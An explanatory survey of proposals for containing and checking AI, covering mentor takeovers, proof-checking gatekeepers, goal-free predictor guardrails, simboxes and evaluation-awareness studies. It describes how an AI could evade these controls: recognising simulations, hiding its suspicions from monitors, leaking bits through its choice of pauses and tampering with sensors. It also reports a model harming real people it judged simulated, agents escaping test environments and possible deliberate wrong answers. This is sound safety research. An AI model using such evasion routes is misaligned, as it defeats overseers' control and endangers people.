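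### A learner that avoids anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the agent's expected value, rather than a measure of distance, to decide when the agent needs help. Real rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes control when the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

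The expected number of these safety takeovers is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / w)

where γ is the discount factor and w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true environment. This limit stays the same however long the agent runs, but it can be high. If L is 1,000, γ is 0.99 and w is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, it is about 6.9 million.

The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it, and these takeovers become rarer very slowly. On the theorem's schedule, again with γ at 0.99, the mentor would be in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 4% around step one trillion.

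In return, Ebtekar and Cohen get a strong safety result. If L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. The mentor needs to know only one safe action, which could be shutting the agent down, and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent also avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so an artificial scientist built this way couldn't make a discovery beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

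### The people who answer

When the simulation pauses, people may have to say what would happen or what the AI should do. The bar owner's learner needs the first kind of answer, which an experiment can often provide. Telling Plaut's learner what to do requires judgement, and even experts may have no answer, as the drug reviewers found with some of the impurities.

Mentors who don't know what to do can usually abort the run. That makes them very safe, but a learner that matches a mentor who always aborts will achieve nothing. Mentors can also run an experiment, but they need to know enough to judge whether it is safe.

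Answering the questions could also take much longer than running the simulation. If a simulation runs 1,000 steps a second, a million steps take about 17 minutes. If 3.2% of those steps lead to a question, as in the one-variable case above, there are about 32,000 questions. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 5,300 hours to answer them, or more than two and a half working years. The answers would take no longer than the computing only if questions came up at most once every 600,000 steps.

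A slow answer isn't dangerous in itself, because the simulation stays paused until the answer arrives, whereas a safety driver in a self-driving car must react while the car is moving. But operators who spend most of the project waiting will be tempted to raise the uncertainty threshold for pausing.

A falling rate of questions may not solve this. In the one-variable case, going from a million steps to a billion cuts the rate from 3.2% to 0.56% but raises the number of questions from 32,000 to 5.6 million. FLARE eventually stopped pausing in its longest aluminium run, but the atoms there kept returning to familiar arrangements, while an AI searching for new drugs would keep encountering unfamiliar ones.

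People also get worse at answering. Hospital staff who hear mostly false alarms begin to respond slowly or ignore them, which is called alarm fatigue. When alarms are very rare, people can go months without seeing a real danger and stop expecting one. Stopping the run makes sure that somebody responds, but that person may click "resume" without looking closely.

Reviewer fatigue can make a more sensitive pause rule less safe. Suppose one rule catches 90% of dangerous steps and pauses so seldom that reviewers stay alert and recognise 99% of the dangers they are shown. About 11% of dangerous steps then get through. A stricter rule catches every dangerous step but produces so many false alarms that tired reviewers recognise only 80% of the dangers, so 20% get through.

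Operators can measure how alert their reviewers are by inserting pauses that contain a known danger and counting how many the reviewers miss. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The method works only for dangers that somebody already knows how to recognise.

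## Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI: checking plans against an explicit world model

Operators would face fewer questions if they checked finished plans instead of every doubtful step. Two research programmes take this approach. Safeguarded AI, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began with a scheme that accepts a plan only if it is proven safe in a reviewed model of the world. Scientist AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, aims to build a predictor with no goals of its own that estimates the chance of harm and blocks risky actions.

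### The gatekeeper

David "davidad" Dalrymple designed the first programme. In the original scheme, the powerful AI is boxed and can affect the world only by submitting plans to a "gatekeeper". Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes roughly these steps:

1. Experts, helped by other AIs, write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the plan affects. Teams of people audit it.
2. They write a safety specification, such as a limit on the chance that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
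3. The AI searches for a plan, and for a proof that the plan meets the specification in the model.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the gatekeeper refuses any plan that fails.

Checking a proof is easy even when finding it takes enormous effort, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. The AI can also be allowed to know that the model is only a model, unlike in simulations designed to hide the real world. Unlike the reviewers of Armstrong's simulated room, a proof checker can't get tired or be persuaded. But it will always pass a plan that exploits a flaw in the model or the specification.

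*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can read, like the video worlds, is level 1. A model that experts have fully audited is level 3, and one with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics is level 4. The programme aimed for levels 2 to 4. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

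### A range in place of a single probability

An ordinary probability model has to assign each outcome a probability, even when nobody knows what it should be. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could also list possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Uncertainty of this kind is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. A proof then has to hold for every possibility on the list.

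For example, suppose an AI plans to make a drug with a new reaction. A batch will poison people if it contains a toxic by-product and the final quality test misses it. The test misses 5% of bad batches. Nobody knows how often the reaction makes the by-product, so the model says only that the chance, q, is between 2% and 80%. The plan's failure chance per batch is

0.05 × q

which is between 0.1% and 4%. The specification allows at most 1%. The AI can't prove that the plan meets this limit, so the gatekeeper refuses it. A model that had to give a single number might have guessed 15% for q. It would have put the failure chance at 0.75% and accepted the plan.

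The refusal also shows what to test, because the plan would pass if q were known to be at most 20%. Chemists can make some batches, analyse them with a slower and more exact method, and throw them away. If q were above 20%, the chance of 14 clean batches in a row would be less than 5%. So after 14 clean batches, the operators can lower the top of the range to 20% with 95% confidence, and the AI can submit the plan again. They would need 31 clean batches for 99.9% confidence. If many of the batches are bad, the AI has to find another plan.

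Without the model, testers would have to give people 299 batches, with no poisonings, to show with 95% confidence that the plan fails less than 1% of the time. The model makes the experiment smaller and much safer, but only if the 5% figure is right. A by-product that closely resembles the drug might get past the quality test far more often, and 14 clean batches would not reveal this.

### When observations leave the model

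The programme's documents call for a monitor and a backup once a plan is running in the real world. In Dalrymple's version, the monitor checks whether incoming data fit the model, especially the claims that the safety proof relied on. If the system can no longer verify that its main policy is safe, it switches to a backup policy that performs the task less well but is safe in a wider range of situations. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a backup with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions about the road. The monitor should trigger the backup before the car leaves the conditions that the main system can handle.

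This is a more selective trigger than adding up prediction errors. Suppose a proof about an electricity grid relies on demand staying between 20 and 40 gigawatts. If the model forecasts 30 and demand turns out to be 33, the forecast was wrong but the proof still holds, so the monitor doesn't need to intervene. It does need to if demand reaches 39.5 and is still rising, because the proof's assumption may soon fail.

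The backup is necessary because a power grid, unlike a simulated world, can't be paused while experts discuss what to do. In both cases, the monitor can check only what someone measures. If the proof assumes that a drug doesn't slow a liver enzyme, and nobody measures the enzyme or the drug's level in the blood, the monitor won't detect when that assumption fails.

### A change of course

ARIA gave the programme £59 million. Its original goal was to show that an AI behind a gatekeeper could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid or improving clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped this would help countries agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

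ARIA planned to have a dedicated team develop the necessary machine learning from the start of 2026 until the programme ends in late 2027, but cancelled this phase before choosing a team. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway.

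Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In a new thesis from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall, proven correct, to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

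The new direction will provide less evidence about simulated laboratories. Software is one of the easiest things to model because its rules are already written down, as they are in Armstrong's virtual worlds. A verified firewall would show that AIs can find very large proofs, but not that anyone can model a liver. For scientific models, Ammann suggests that the programme may need to check consistency instead of correctness, which is a much weaker test because a consistent model can still be wrong.

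### Whether anyone can write the model

Critics doubt that an adequate model of the world is possible. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include uncertainty, so that poor knowledge leads to weaker guarantees instead of false ones. They also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated plan against humanity only if it could predict the world well, which would mean that accurate models are possible. Finally, they point out that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit.

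The argument about dangerous AIs is the least convincing of these. An AI's knowledge may be spread across billions of parameters that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would be a general intelligence. An AI also needs to predict the outcome of only the plan it uses, while the gatekeeper's model must cover every plan the AI might submit.

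They handle human behaviour by listing everything a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. But a complete list may rule out every useful plan. If the model allows that any technician might skip the quality test, the drug plan's chance of failure could be as high as 80%, and it would take at least about 300 clean batches to bring it below 1%.

The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but does not claim that it will succeed. One critic commented that it is "risible" to claim that anyone could write models that are certain to cover the truth and still precise enough to be useful. Another comment raises the question of how anyone would write such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Human psychology is hard to cover with the list of behaviours because a persuasive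 AI can get people to do things that nobody thought to include.

The critic who used the word "risible" liked the idea of monitoring the system as it runs, but thought a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Monitoring is useful because the proof guarantees safety only if the model is right, and the monitor partly checks whether it is. But the critic has identified a problem with the word "guaranteed", which suggests more than a proof about a model can provide.

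### Errors that pass through the proof

Suppose the model omits drug B's effect on the liver enzyme that removes drug A. The AI can then prove that the level of A stays safe, and the proof will be valid even though the patient is in danger.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for such errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

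(1 − ε)^n

A month of treatment with a decision every hour has 720 steps. If ε is 0.01%, the result is about 93%. If the proof allows a 1% chance of failure, the real chance of failure could be about 8%, mostly from the model.

This calculation helps decide how accurate a model has to be, but it requires an estimate of ε. Because of model exploitation, an estimate based on ordinary cases could be far too low for the plans an AI submits. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that optimisation can exploit small flaws in a safety specification.

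### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting the harm estimate from a Scientist AI instead. This system would generate theories that explain its data, then use them to answer questions. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. Nobody would have to write the world model by hand, but it would be harder to audit than a handwritten one.

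A predictor with goals could mislead its users, for example by calling a dangerous action safe. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe two ways to prevent this. One is to label claims in the training data with their sources. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true, and the predictor has to work out separately whether the Earth is flat. The other is to never reward the predictor during training for what happens after people use its predictions. Unlike Armstrong's room, which tries to confine an AI's goals, this design tries to produce an AI without any.

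Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is still under way, and that they are testing each component at increasing scales. The Scientist AI would not run experiments itself or have the goal of gaining knowledge beyond what it can infer from its data. Bengio and colleagues think its predictions could still help people design experiments. This would suit a scheme in which the system pauses and people decide what to test.

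### The most cautious plausible theory

The predictor will usually have several theories that fit the data, and they may disagree about harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how to set a cautious limit. Suppose there are four theories about a new molecule:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
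|---|---|---|
| It breaks down harmlessly | 70% | 0.1% |
| It builds up slowly | 25% | 0.2% |
| It blocks a liver enzyme | 4% | 4% |
| It damages DNA | 1% | 30% |

The probability-weighted average chance of harm is 0.58%, so a guardrail that set a 1% limit on this average would allow the molecule. But if the enzyme theory is true, the chance of harm is 4%.

The cautious rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps the theory in position n if

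Pₙ ≥ α × (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ)

and then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it has kept. With α at 0.05, it keeps only the top two theories, so its estimate is 0.2% and it allows the molecule. With α at 0.02, it also keeps the enzyme theory. The estimates now range from 0.1% to 4%, as in the drug plan, and the guardrail blocks the molecule. With α at 0.005, it keeps all four, and the estimate is 30%.

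Bengio and colleagues proved that the rule has at least a 1 − δ chance of never dropping the true theory if α is less than δ times that theory's prior probability. As long as the rule keeps the true theory, the real chance of harm never exceeds the estimate. This holds even when an AI's own choices affect which data come in, as they would in a simulated laboratory. But if there were 1,000 equally likely theories at the start, a 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.00005. The rule would then keep some very improbable theories, and any one of them could block an action by predicting a high chance of harm.

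The proof also assumes that the true theory is among those the predictor considers. If it isn't, the data will tend to favour the theories that come closest, which may predict ordinary events well but be wrong about harm. The bar owner's learner had the same weakness when its list of suspects left out the truth. Unlike learners such as those of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the cautious rule relies on its theories alone and can't ask a mentor.

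The theories "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" fit the data equally well while the sensors work, and an AI could exploit this by tampering with the sensors. If α is small enough, the cautious rule will probably keep both theories until the sensors first fail. While it keeps both, it can block an action that would disable the sensors, provided that tampering counts as harm under the theory about actual harm.

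### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Some levers pay more than others, and the machine explodes if a payout is too high, so the player's interest in winning conflicts with safety. Each game lasts up to 25 rounds, and the guardrail can forbid the player to pull a lever. The machine has 1,024 possible settings.

With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as a guardrail that used the average chance of harm, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The cautious rule therefore had no clear advantage in this test.

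The limit on risk also mattered. Even a guardrail given the true settings failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per round, which compounds to about a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 rounds.

A range of harm estimates can also support a decision to wait. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that a guardrail with such a range should use its upper end to decide whether to deploy, abstain or defer. In the drug example, a sensible version of this rule would deploy if the whole range were below 1%, abstain if it were all above 1%, and defer if it ran from 0.1% to 4%. Deferring would give people time for the 14 test batches.

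### Whether training could produce a dishonest predictor

Training could still produce a predictor that hides danger by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved a limit on the chance of this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

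Those numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing a complicated disaster would take many coordinated false predictions, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards the predictor for causing a disaster. A critic might object that a capable predictor could still develop hidden goals, but Bengio and colleagues argue that it would then have to keep up a consistent pattern of false predictions, which would worsen its fit to the training objective. They acknowledge that some of the predictor's internal beliefs might never appear in its explanations.

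The argument excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it mostly concerns harms that need many false predictions. But in a simulated laboratory, a single such mistake about a flu virus could be enough to kill everyone who catches it. The theorem also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so, like the gatekeeper's proof, it will miss any danger that leaves no sign in the data.

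The guardrail in this design withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. The system can then fall back on a safe policy. Blocking matters because advice alone can backfire. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent handling an appeal to restore a video. A different guardrail, SafePred, predicted zero risk and told the agent to produce a safer next action. The agent went ahead with its original action because it took the zero as confirmation that it had met all the procedural conditions.

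## Whether a simulated world can contain the AI

A guardrail can block only the actions that reach it, so it does little if the AI can affect the world in some other way. Armstrong's room addresses this by giving the AI goals that refer only to the simulation. Other writers would keep the AI from learning that anything exists outside the simulation.

### Growing up in a simbox

In the 2022 post *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposed testing AIs in a "simbox", short for "simulation sandbox". This is a virtual world in which AIs grow up together and have to cooperate and compete to survive. The aim is to compare AI designs by seeing how capable each AI becomes and how it treats others, rather than to have the AIs solve real problems such as curing cancer. The simplest simbox could be a text adventure with a language model as the game master.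 Later ones might look like Minecraft or a photorealistic fantasy film.

These worlds have no computers. Magic replaces technology, so an AI can show a talent for invention by working out how spells combine, without learning any real physics. Magic also allows a final test, in which the winning AI becomes powerful enough either to sacrifice its own life to revive all the others or to rule forever over a world without them. Human judges score its conduct. They can also copy the losers out of several worlds and ask the copies which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

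The judges can read the AIs' thoughts without the AIs knowing they have judges, so Cannell worries more about religion than about escape. An AI that expects a god to reward it after death has a reason to behave well whatever its values are, so the judges would learn very little about those values from its good behaviour. The designers would therefore have to write worlds whose religions don't reward kindness.

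The designers use the judges' scores to decide which AI designs to develop further. Over many rounds, this favours designs that look kind to the judges, even if no AI ever suspects that it has an audience. Armstrong warned about the same selection for approval. Cannell argues that the AIs can't learn to please the judges because they never see the scores, but this selection doesn't depend on that.

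### Why ignorance might be enough

An AI in a simbox would lack even the concepts of computation and simulation. Its senses would also be tuned to the simulated physics, so an AI from a cartoon world would find our world as hard to accept as we would find one with four dimensions of space. Cannell doesn't think intelligence makes up for missing knowledge. Had Einstein been born in a village in 400 BCE, he would probably have become a farmer, or at best a philosopher like Plato.

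Cannell accepts that the argument has limits. A moderately superhuman AI that had read much of the internet could be hard to contain, so Cannell wouldn't put one in a simbox. A superintelligence might also infer the rough shape of the outside world from a single short life, but Cannell thinks this would take about as much computing power as a whole civilisation has, and that people would notice.

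A commenter on Cannell's earlier post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, compared the plan to ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant adult manipulator. Cannell replied that confining an AI that knows about its captors is a different problem from confining one that doesn't know it is in a box.

That is a good reply for an AI of roughly human ability that has never seen anything from our world. But it would be hard to keep everything out. People would design the worlds, language models would fill in the details, and human-controlled characters might guide the AIs' early training. All of these would bring in traces of human language and concerns.

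An AI kept ignorant of the real world also can't do useful work in a simulated laboratory, because designing a drug for people requires knowledge of real chemistry and biology. Cannell would give that knowledge only to designs that had passed testing, in one more training run, which keeps the extra cost low. But this run produces a new AI with a different upbringing, and Cannell believes that minds differ mainly because of upbringing. A design that turned out kind in a simulated world of magic might not be kind after training on the internet.

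### Training a frontier model on an invented world

A proposal from 2026 extends the idea to the most powerful language models. Today's models would write an entire fictional world, and developers would train the next model on that world alone. For real work, developers would give the model only the facts the task required. Each generation of models would help remove traces of our world from the training data for the next.

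Unlike Cannell's proposal, this one would let the model develop the idea that it lives in a simulation. A second model would watch the first one's thoughts and end the run when that idea appears. The author thinks deleting the idea would be a mistake, because the model could still reason towards escape in a way the monitor doesn't recognise. The developers would also build a fake outer world that is easier to break into than the real one, so that a model trying to escape would probably go there first and set off an alarm.

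The most obvious objection is that confining an AI to a simulated world gives up almost every present use of AI, because people want models that know about real laws, real software and real diseases. One answer is that a weaker AI, trained on the real world, could pick out the concepts relevant to each task and pass them to the confined AI. For drug design, though, the relevant concepts might include most of biochemistry.

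The author admits that a model might reconstruct our world from faint statistical traces in the invented one, and that the margin of safety is small. A thief who stole the model could also tell it about the real world and run it without the monitor.

### How an AI could recognise a simulation

Some AI researchers have suggested moving an AI through a series of larger and larger simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world and so it always behaves. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a capable AI would know when it had reached the real world. Unlike the world of Minecraft, the real world is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist. It also contains far more computing power than the AI uses.

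The world's response to the AI is another clue to whether that world is simulated. If the AI makes a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, a billion trades by people and ordinary programs might follow within a day. Operators could easily fake a billion foolish trades, but sensible reactions to the AI's trade would be much harder to fake.

Operators could partly fake the computing power by slowing the simulation down. Suppose the AI finds a simulated computer that should perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, but the real hardware can provide only 10¹⁵. Each simulated second then takes about 17 minutes of real time. The AI doesn't notice the delay, but the operators wait about six weeks for an hour-long calculation to finish. Memory is harder to fake because slowing the simulation doesn't add any.

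These arguments are strong against a plan that depends on the AI mistaking reality for a simulation, but weaker against the simbox. An AI might conclude from the small size of its world that something larger contains it, and still know nothing about networks, programmers or people. It would need to know about some of these to plan an escape.

### How often current models recognise tests

Today's frontier models do know about networks and programmers, and they often suspect they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript's origin, which the researchers had selected because they worked best for that model. The models' AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies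 scored higher than that company's older ones.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts and reported a best score of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their scores can't show how much models improved in between. Both studies also asked the models directly, which measures what they can recognise rather than what they think about unprompted. A model could also have hidden its ability by deliberately answering wrongly.

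Many of the tests in *EvalDetectBench* were short exam-style questions, and a careful simulation is much harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had a language model simulate the tasks from coding sessions at the UK's AI Security Institute (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). When they showed models a real session next to a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

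The models were better at recognising simulations that tested whether they would sabotage safety research. Their reasoning often included the observation that the situation was unusually sensitive, and more realistic software wouldn't remove that clue. Armstrong's room has the same problem. An AI given one patient, a month's supplies and a complete set of surgical tools has good reason to think somebody arranged the situation.

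*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which the model continues real conversations. This brings its suspicion that it is being tested close to the level in ordinary use. The method wouldn't help a simbox, because the realism comes from real conversations, which a simbox has to keep out.

The newest OpenAI model in these studies, GPT-6 Astra, was also the most likely to suspect that its environment was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 cybersecurity scenarios in which another language model invented the result of every command. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for each of the other six models.

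In more than half of their runs, most of the eight models at least considered whether the internet services they were using were simulated. A monitor that ended a run at the first such thought would have cut short most of these models' runs. A model trained on an invented world might consider this less often, but nobody has tested it.

An AI's suspicions can also be wrong. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that the model spotted a real bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, but also reported an error that didn't exist after miscounting a file's fingerprint.

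Mistaking reality for a simulation is more dangerous. In July 2026, during an evaluation by the institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions against real people while stating that those people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues later examined the model's arguments for this claim. One was that a software project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. When they asked seven models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured a simulation.

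An AI that is unsure whether its world is simulated may conclude that nothing it does matters because nobody in that world is real. This weakens the plan of keeping the AI unsure, which assumes that doubt will make it careful in case the people watching can punish it.

### What gets out when people look

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that a perfectly leakproof simulation would be useless. People gain something from a simulated world only if they observe it, and observing it lets out information that affects what they think and do. Armstrong's room leaks information by design, since its purpose is to produce a method of treatment that researchers will study.

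Operators can still limit the leak. When an AI's risks are high compared with its benefits, Cannell would let only a score, or nothing at all, out of the simbox. But this is hard to reconcile with having judges read the AIs' thoughts, since the judges will remember some of what they read. Cannell's best defence is that an AI that doesn't know it has readers can't write for them, but this fails for a model that has learned about people from the internet.

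Limiting how much information an AI can output protects better against persuasion than against a harmful product. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, choosing one molecule from a list of a million carries about 20 bits, and a page of English carries roughly 3,000. With 20 bits, an AI can't present much of an argument, but it can select a poisonous molecule from the list.

### What the undecidability proof covers

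Alfonseca and colleagues proved in 2021 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input.

Suppose that somebody had a perfect harm checker. Take any harmless program T with an input I, and write a new program that works as follows:

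1. Run T on I.
2. If T stops, do something harmful.

The new program causes harm exactly when T stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used to determine whether T stops, for any T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no perfect harm checker exists.

This rules out a checker that works for every program, but a particular program may still be possible to check. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but grants that people can verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

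Operators can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and run only the programs it approves. Safeguarded AI's gatekeeper similarly rejects plans that lack a proof. This approach will block some harmless programs.

A time limit also helps. No general method can predict whether every program will eventually stop, but running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit. If the program runs in a sealed simulation, a harmful step affects only simulated people. However, the run shows only what the program does in that simulation during that time, not what it would do later or in a different world.

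A system that can be checked in principle may still be impractical to check. A system with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a frontier model has trillions of bits. Operators couldn't check every state, so they would need a design with enough structure to allow a short proof. Today's language models don't have that structure.

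The proof is also about predicting what a program will do, while a real box can fail because someone built it incorrectly. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments, as Bloomberg reported that December in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

### What crosses the boundary during a pause

The AI can't detect a pause if the operators stop it and its world together, because the next simulated moment follows directly from the last one, however long the pause lasts. Commenters on Cannell's earlier post made the same point about a simulation that stops for a day to compute one difficult event. But the AI will notice the pause if it keeps running while its world is stopped, or if it can read a clock outside the simulation.

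Operators can also return the simulation to an earlier state, which removes the AI's memory of what came after it. In tests by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, the model running the simulation could do this when GPT-6 Astra identified a mistake, and then produce a corrected result. This works only if somebody realises that the AI has noticed. An AI that kept its suspicion out of its visible reasoning would continue with the evidence still in its memory.

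Cannell's earlier post assumes that information enters the simulated world only once, when people build it. Resuming the simulation with an experimental result breaks that assumption. The AI learns something about real chemistry from the measurement, and may learn more from its details. Raw instrument readings, for example, can contain a faint hum from the electricity supply, at 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. A capable AI could learn from this roughly where the laboratory is.

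A new result can also contradict the simulated past. Suppose the operators learn that a family of molecules slows the liver enzyme, and add this law to the simulator. A week earlier in simulated time, the AI had given the patient another drug from that family, and the enzyme had kept working at full speed. An AI that compares its records will find that the laws of nature have changed. To hide the change, the operators would have to rewind the simulation to before the patient took the earlier drug and rerun the week.

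Information also flows outwards, because the AI's choices determine where the simulator becomes uncertain. If 1,024 untested reactions would each trigger a pause, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits to the people who run the experiment, and it also leads them to mix real chemicals. A hundred such pauses can carry 1,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph of English.

The AI could learn about the operators this way too. It might try increasingly dangerous reactions and see which ones return results. If the operators refuse a reaction but let the run continue, the AI learns from the refusal what they are afraid of. Ending the run for good after a refusal would prevent this, as long as no later run builds on what that AI learned.

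An AI that knows nothing of the world outside the simulation wouldn't trigger pauses on purpose, but it could still learn to trigger them. If pauses tend to be followed by a more accurate simulator and higher scores, training across many pauses will reward whatever behaviour triggers them. Resetting the AI after each pause removes that reward, but also removes the AI's reason to explore promising reactions.

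### Limits on what to ask and what to return

Operators could restrict the flow of information in both directions. To limit what comes in, they could round each result, then enter it as a change to the simulator's laws, never as a message. A measurement to six digits carries about 20 bits. Rounding it to the nearest 10% between 0 and 100% leaves 11 possible values, or about 3.5 bits. Rounding would do little harm in the example with drugs A and B, where the operators tolerated an error of 10%, but it would do a lot of harm in a long synthesis, where errors add up.

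Operators could limit how much information gets out by testing reactions in fixed groups. If they divide the 1,024 reactions into groups of 32 and always test a whole group, the AI's choice carries 5 bits instead of 10. The chemists do 32 times as much work, although some of the extra results may prevent later pauses. Somebody would also have to remove the dangerous reactions from every group in advance, which requires knowing which ones they are.

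People could also replace the AI's exact question with a more general one. Instead of testing what happens to drug A in the presence of the AI's new molecule, chemists might study how the enzyme responds to several related molecules that they already know to be safe. They would not have to make the AI's molecule, but the simulator would have to extrapolate to it from the others, and the pause rule might stop the run again at the same place.

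How much each limit matters depends on what the AI already knows. Rounding results and hiding the hum of the power supply make sense for an AI from a simbox, because it should learn as little as possible about our world. These limits do almost nothing for a frontier model that was trained on chemistry journals. With such a model, operators should worry most about which of the molecules it proposes they are willing to make.
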